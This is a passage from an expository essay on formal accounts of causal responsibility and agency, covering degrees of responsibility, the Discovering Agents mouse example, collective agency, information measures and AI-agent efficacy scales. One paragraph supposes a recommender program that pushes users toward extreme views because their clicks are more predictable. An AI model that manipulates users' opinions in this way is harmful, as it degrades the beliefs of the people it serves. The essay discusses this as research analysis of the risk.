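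Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a *degree of responsibility* in 2004 to describe such contributions. It is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before this person's vote became decisive. In the 11 to 0 vote, five others would have to switch to make it 6 to 5, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. For someone on the winning side, the degree is 1/3 after an 8 to 3 vote and 1 after a 6 to 5 vote.

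These numbers add up to 11/6 in the unanimous vote and to 6 in the closest one, so they are not shares of a fixed total. They also don't reflect how likely the changes were. The 1/6 is the same whether the other voters were wavering or had decided years before. The difference in probability is a better measure of how much influence a voter could have expected to have.

### Objections to the definition of actual cause

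Whether Suzy's throw counts as a cause depends on which variables the model contains. If the model leaves Billy out and has the bottle shatter in every case, her throw is not a cause. If both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, a model that includes only who threw gives the two throws identical roles, and each is only part of a cause. But if the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle, we can hold fixed that Billy's rock missed. The bottle would then have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause and Billy's is not. The richer model gives the better answer here, but we know this partly because we already know which child broke the bottle.

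Degrees of responsibility have the same weakness. If a party leader controls five of the 11 votes and the model represents those five as one variable, changing that variable alone makes another voter decisive. That voter's responsibility rises from 1/6 to 1/2, although the voter did nothing different.

A deeper objection is that two situations can have the same equations but call for different judgments. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, which nobody has poisoned. The person survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, just as the bottle breaks if Suzy or Billy throws. When both children throw and the model records only the throws, the definition makes each throw part of a cause of the breakage. It must therefore make the antidote part of a cause of the survival, which seems wrong when there was nothing to protect against. Halpern and others have responded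 by ranking situations by how normal they are, so that the definition can discount the possibility of poisoning. But the equations do not supply the ranking, and people can disagree about what is normal.

Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, argue that structural equations are also poorly suited to representing the order of events and changes that don't last. They instead describe the world as a sequence of actions and allow for responses the agent cannot control. In their example, a robot that enters a risky location may or may not become vulnerable to attack. An action *certainly causes* an outcome if it is an actual cause under every pattern of responses, and *possibly causes* it if it is an actual cause under at least one. Checking every pattern quickly becomes impractical, since ten actions with two possible responses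 each give 1,024 patterns. Khan and colleagues therefore develop a way to work backwards from the outcome to conditions at the start.

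## What a causal difference does not show about agency

Systems that few people would call agents can meet the definition of causal relevance. A falling rock that strikes a ledge can bounce left or right. If forcing it left makes it hit one hut and forcing it right makes it hit another, its operations are causally relevant to which hut survives. A random number generator wired to a lamp also meets the definition, because forcing its output to 1 lights the lamp and forcing it to 0 leaves the lamp dark. A thermostat with a working heater meets it too, though opinions differ about whether a thermostat is an agent.

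Excluding the rock because bouncing merely happens to it requires a further condition that separates what a thing does from what happens to it. Researchers disagree about which condition to add.

### Adapting to different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to make a profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

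Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

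and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Changing the ice or the cheese changes which choice is better:

| p | q | Probability of cheese if forced to choose right | Probability of cheese if forced to choose left | Choice of a mouse that knows p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

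A clockwork mouse that always chose right would have the same two probabilities as the real mouse in every row. Forcing the choice overrides whatever rule the mouse follows, so comparing the operations cannot distinguish the two. Unlike the clockwork mouse, the real mouse switches to the left when the cheese moves.

Kenton and colleagues give each variable a *mechanism variable*, which describes how that variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism variable for the mouse's position is p, the one for getting the cheese is q, and the one for the mouse's choice is its decision rule. An intervention on a mechanism applies to every trial, so the mouse can learn about it. For instance, an experimenter could put the cheese on the left in 90% of trials and wait for the mouse's behaviour to settle. Pushing the mouse to the right in a single trial is an ordinary intervention, which gives the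 mouse no chance to adapt.

The test for adaptation therefore also compares interventions. The investigator holds the other mechanisms fixed, sets q to 0.9 and then to 0.1, and checks whether the mouse's decision rule changes. Colder ice might change the rule simply by making the mouse sluggish, so Kenton and colleagues also require the change to disappear when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. If the rule still changed, the mouse would be responding to something other than the consequences of its choice.

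A similar step identifies the goal. DeepMind (2022) explains in a summary of the work that if the mouse's position stopped affecting whether it got the cheese, the mouse would no longer adapt its decision to the ice. Its position therefore matters to it only as a means. The cheese is not a means to anything else in the model, so the procedure labels it as the goal. Like other judgments about agency, this one depends on the chosen frame. If the investigator left the cheese out of the model, the mouse's goal would appear to be its position.

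Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly under strong assumptions. Agents must learn of every change in a mechanism, always choose the best policy, and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. The experimenter must also be able to make any variable follow any deterministic rule. Real animals and firms satisfy these assumptions only approximately. For example, a mouse that has not noticed that the cheese has moved will keep going to the old location, and an investigator who stops too early could wrongly conclude that the mouse is not an agent.

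This definition requires only that the agent's actions *could* have an effect. If p is 0.5, the mouse's choice has no effect on whether it gets the cheese, but the mouse is still an agent because it would adapt if the floor became less slippery. Likewise, a rain dancer whose dancing has no effect on the rain is still an agent if they would stop on noticing that dances had begun to drive the rain away.

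Adaptation also helps to separate directed influence from side effects. Some researchers worry that a recommender program could push users towards extreme views, because such users click more predictably. One proposed remedy is to reward the program for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the program's policy. The program would then be adapting to how it influences people, so its influence on their opinions would not be a mere side effect.

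### Thermostats and their designers

Suppose somebody replaces a heater with a cooler. The existing thermostat will keep switching the device on when the room is cold, making the room colder. It does not adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the device would cool the room, they would have built a thermostat that switched it on when the room was warm. The thermostat together with its design process therefore counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer changes.

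They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. However, including that process makes the condition easy to meet. A tap would pass because plumbers would have designed it differently if water behaved differently, and a knee jerk would pass because evolution would have given people different reflexes in a different world. In these cases the design process adapts, which is no reason to call the tap an agent.

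People can adapt without anyone redesigning them, partly because others can tell them what has changed. A finished program might do the same if it could read a notice that two buttons had swapped functions. One could describe this as a change of policy, or as a fixed policy responding to a new input. The definition gives different results under the two descriptions, so an investigator has to specify in advance what counts as an input.

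### Groups that act as one agent

Kenton and colleagues' procedure attributes decisions that serve the same goal to a single agent, so it merges a person and a robot assistant that share a goal. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake. In other cases, treating several agents as one may be correct. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that a group is a collective agent when we can predict its joint behaviour by treating it as rational and goal-directed.

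Under one definition, a single agent is something that responds rationally to a goal, whatever the other mechanisms are. This is too easy to satisfy, since even a rock responds rationally to a goal that rates all outcomes equally. A *non-trivial* agent must therefore also behave differently in at least two settings of the other mechanisms. A group counts as one agent if a simpler model, with a single agent in place of the group, gives the same predictions as the detailed model under every intervention that can be translated from one to the other.

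In an *actor-critic* program, the critic learns to predict the reward for each action, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part has the reward as its goal, but the program as a whole seems to pursue it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with one reward-maximising agent makes correct predictions about the pair.

They also prove that some groups cannot be non-trivial agents. If every part follows a rule that never responds to changes in other mechanisms, as in a pile of rocks, the whole does not respond either. The proof assumes that the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group's behaviour directly depends, and that every intervention in the simpler model corresponds to one in the detailed model.

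In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their own country should pollute. Each citizen benefited from some pollution at home but suffered from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as an agent. They compared the errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original levels:

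| How each country decides | Error if countries are treated as agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for the costs that their votes impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

A given amount of pollution from one country adds the same amount to the world total under all three voting rules, so the countries' operations are equally relevant to that total. But only the first two rules make a country behave predictably like an agent. The failure of the third is weaker evidence, because the researchers tried only one family of goals and one way of learning how citizens' preferences translate into a country's, and another goal might have fitted better.

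### Equal influence with opposite results

LuValle and colleagues show that a system can respond to its circumstances, and influence them in turn, while doing the opposite of what it should. In their example, a fair coin sets a challenge of 0 or 1. A sensor stores the challenge in a controller's memory, the controller acts, and an actuator turns the action into a response, which should match the challenge. The sensor and the actuator each make an error 10% of the time, and the link from memory to action does so 5% of the time. One controller does what its memory indicates, another does the reverse, and a third acts at random:

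| Controller | Information passed from memory to action | Probability that the response is right |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its memory | 0.71 bits | 0.788 |
| Reverses its memory | 0.71 bits | 0.212 |
| Acts at random | 0 bits | 0.5 |

The first two controllers also have the same amounts of information passing through the sensor and the actuator. With no errors anywhere, one would always be right and the other always wrong. The amounts still match because information measures how well one can work out the input from the output, and reversing every action doesn't make that harder.

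Comparing the available actions is even less informative. If all three controllers use the same actuator, forcing action 1 produces response 1 with probability 0.9, and forcing action 0 produces it with probability 0.1. The total variation distance between the two response distributions is therefore 0.8 for all three controllers, including the one that acts at random. To find out which controller works, an investigator has to know when each one performs each action and which response the task requires. If the task were to make the response differ from the challenge, the second controller would be the one that works.

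Causal influence is still necessary for this task. LuValle and colleagues prove that if the response is wrong with probability ε, and ε is below one half, each of the three links must carry at least

1 − h(ε) bits

where h(ε) is the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability ε. The reason is that information about the challenge cannot increase as it passes along the chain. A controller that is right 78.8% of the time needs at least 0.25 bits at every link. The theorem applies only if the challenge is unpredictable, no single response suits both challenges, and there is no other route from the challenge to the response. Someone who carries an umbrella every day can stay dry without any information about the weather.

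Influence without any function seems to be common. LuValle and colleagues studied 2,000 random pairs of cellular automaton rules and scored each pair by multiplying the agent's retention of a change by the total influence between the agent and its surroundings. The score was positive for 1,625 pairs, although none of them had a task to perform.

### Lasting and making a difference

Tsiokos requires an agent both to persist as a unit and to have feasible operations that lead to different futures. A stone can last for millions of years without having any choice of operations. A spark can make a large difference, depending on whether it lands on dry grass or wet ground, but it can be gone within a second.

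To measure whether a description picks out something stable, Tsiokos groups the detailed states of the artificial ring world under broad labels. The calculation takes a label x, chooses the hidden details at random, runs the world for a fixed number of steps and finds the most likely label at the end, E(x). The *defect* is the proportion of labels for which

E(E(x)) ≠ E(x)

With two steps, the defect was 1 when the agent could not repair itself and 0 when it could. In a separate calculation, increasing the agent's skill raised its median empowerment from 0.73 to 1.34 bits. These results support treating persistence and influence as different properties with different causes.

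The defect is an imperfect measure of persistence. If every state soon leads to the label "destroyed", then E(x) and E(E(x)) are both "destroyed" and the defect is 0. But something that alternates reliably between two labels, like a heart that contracts and relaxes, can have a defect of 1. Tsiokos separately calculates the states in which an agent can stay safe, which deals with the first problem. Requiring both persistence and influence still doesn't exclude a random number generator that controls the lamp and stays intact whatever it does.

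### Choice and effect in recorded data

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose conditions that an investigator can check without intervening. Let S be the recorded state before an action, A the action and S′ the next state. A system has agency if it meets three conditions:

- *Choice*: H(A | S) > 0, so the state does not fully determine the action.
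- *Effect*: I(A; S′ | S) > 0, so the action helps to predict the next state even when one already knows S.
- *Predictive asymmetry*: H(S′ | S, A) ≠ H(S, A | S′), so predicting forwards and inferring backwards leave different amounts of uncertainty.

Here H is entropy and I is mutual information. If S includes every common cause of the action and the next state, observing an action in a given state gives the same probabilities for the next state as forcing that action. The effect condition then detects the same differences as the interventional test, at least between actions that the system sometimes performs in the same state. But if S leaves out a common cause, the condition can give the wrong answer. For example, if S leaves out the state of the sky, the rain dancer appears to affect the rain.

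The opposite error occurs with reliable systems. The information an action carries cannot exceed the uncertainty about the action, so

I(A; S′ | S) ≤ H(A | S)

If a thermostat always switches on in a cold room, knowing the temperature leaves no uncertainty about what it will do. Both quantities are zero, and the thermostat appears to have no effect, although forcing its switch would change the temperature.

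The inequality also means that any system that meets the effect condition automatically meets the choice condition. The asymmetry condition adds little either. Expanding the entropies gives

H(S′ | S, A) − H(S, A | S′) = H(S′) − H(S, A)

If the system is in a steady state, H(S′) equals H(S) and the right-hand side becomes −H(A | S), so the asymmetry is the negative of the amount of choice. Hafez and colleagues found an asymmetry of about zero in a simulated double pendulum, which has no actions, and −0.56 in programs that control a simulated running robot. They interpret the difference as a sign of agency. But in a steady state, any system whose actions are partly random has a negative asymmetry, whether or not they serve a purpose.

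The conditions of choice and effect often disagree with Kenton and colleagues' definition, even about systems whose operations are all causally relevant:

| System | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Does it show choice and effect in the records? |
|---|---|---|
| Rock that bounces left or right because of unrecorded bumps | No | Yes |
| Random number generator that controls a lamp | No | Yes |
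| Installed thermostat that always follows the temperature | No | No |
| Mouse that has learned to go right every time | Yes | No |

It is hard to accept that the generator has agency but the mouse does not. The mouse loses its "choice" by learning which option is better, and would regain it by making occasional random mistakes. Hafez and colleagues consider learning and adaptation important but classify them as parts of intelligence rather than agency. They therefore attribute agency to a trained program whose policy no longer changes, whereas Kenton and colleagues generally attribute it only to the program together with its training.

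### Inferring an agent and its aims from data

In *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, Compagno and Zennaro (2026) start with a system whose mechanisms are known and look for signs that somebody is acting on it. In their first example, the weather and a heater both affect the temperature of a room, but the weather has no effect on the heater. Yet in the records, the heater is on exactly when the weather is bad, and the room is always warm. If the causal model is right, the likely explanation is that somebody turns on the heater when the room would otherwise be cold.

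They represent this with two copies of the system under the same background conditions. One shows what would have happened if nobody had acted, and the other shows what did happen. An *intentional intervention* sets the operation to f(y), where y is the value the outcome would have had without the agent. For example, the agent turns on the heater because bad weather would otherwise have made the room cold. This explains the correlation without the room's actual temperature having to influence the heater that produced it.

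The same records would mislead anyone using them to judge the heater's effect, because the room is equally warm whether the heater is on or off.

The second example concerns the agent's aim. Smoking gives pleasure and leaves tar in the lungs, so observing both effects does not show which one people smoke for. Compagno and Zennaro suggest changing each effect separately. If people stop smoking when it no longer gives pleasure, but continue when it no longer leaves tar, they smoke for the pleasure. The formal definitions of intention discussed earlier use a related thought experiment, in which the outcome is guaranteed whatever the agent does.

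These inferences depend on several assumptions:

- The agent knows the system's true causal structure.
- Background conditions, such as the weather, stay nearly constant while the agent acts.
- The causal model leaves out no common cause of its variables.

An agent's actions can make a causal difference even if the agent is not rational or does not choose the best action. Compagno and Zennaro tested both inferences on simulated data, where the assumptions held by construction.

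In a real house, the third assumption is the most doubtful. A timer that runs the heater in winter would also make heating coincide with bad weather, although the timer does not respond to the temperature. Even if something is controlling the temperature, a thermostat would produce the same records as a person, so the method is better at detecting control than at showing what kind of thing exercises it. The method can also miss an agent. Someone who leaves the heater on all year creates no unexpected correlation, and Compagno and Zennaro accept that the absence of one does not rule out an agent.

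Another difficulty with the smoking test is that a smoker might continue out of habit after the pleasure has gone, or might not yet have noticed the change. As with the mouse, the investigator has to allow enough time for the behaviour to adapt.

### Whether agency requires an effect

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, say that a system that cannot influence its environment, or has no goal, is not an agent. They describe AI agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy, scored from E.0 to E.5, combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. A system that can only observe scores E.0 in any environment. One with limited influence scores E.1 in a simulation, E.2 if it acts on the world through people, and E.3 if it acts physically. Complete control of a physical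 environment scores E.5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer these scores as rough guidance for regulators.

Tsiokos equates agency with making a difference, but also requires an agent to persist. A 2023 post by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treats influence as one of eight dimensions of agency and gives more weight to adaptation. The standard conception in philosophy requires the capacity to act intentionally, but not that the action succeed.

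This disagreement is partly about what a definition of agency is for. Regulators who want to know how much harm a system could do need to know its actual influence, and a powerful machine with no goals may concern them more than a clever one that can only give advice. Kenton and colleagues' definition is more useful for predicting how a system will behave after its circumstances change, because the system's present influence is weak evidence of how it will adapt.

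But the accounts also conflict on particular cases. Suppose a program that manages a warehouse loses its connection to the machines and can only watch the cameras. The program is no longer an agent in that warehouse by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criterion, but it still is by Kenton and colleagues' definition if it would adapt its policy once its commands had effects again. As with the paralysed patient, it is more natural to say that the program has lost its agency over particular outcomes, and the ability to adapt is a better guide to whether it is an agent.
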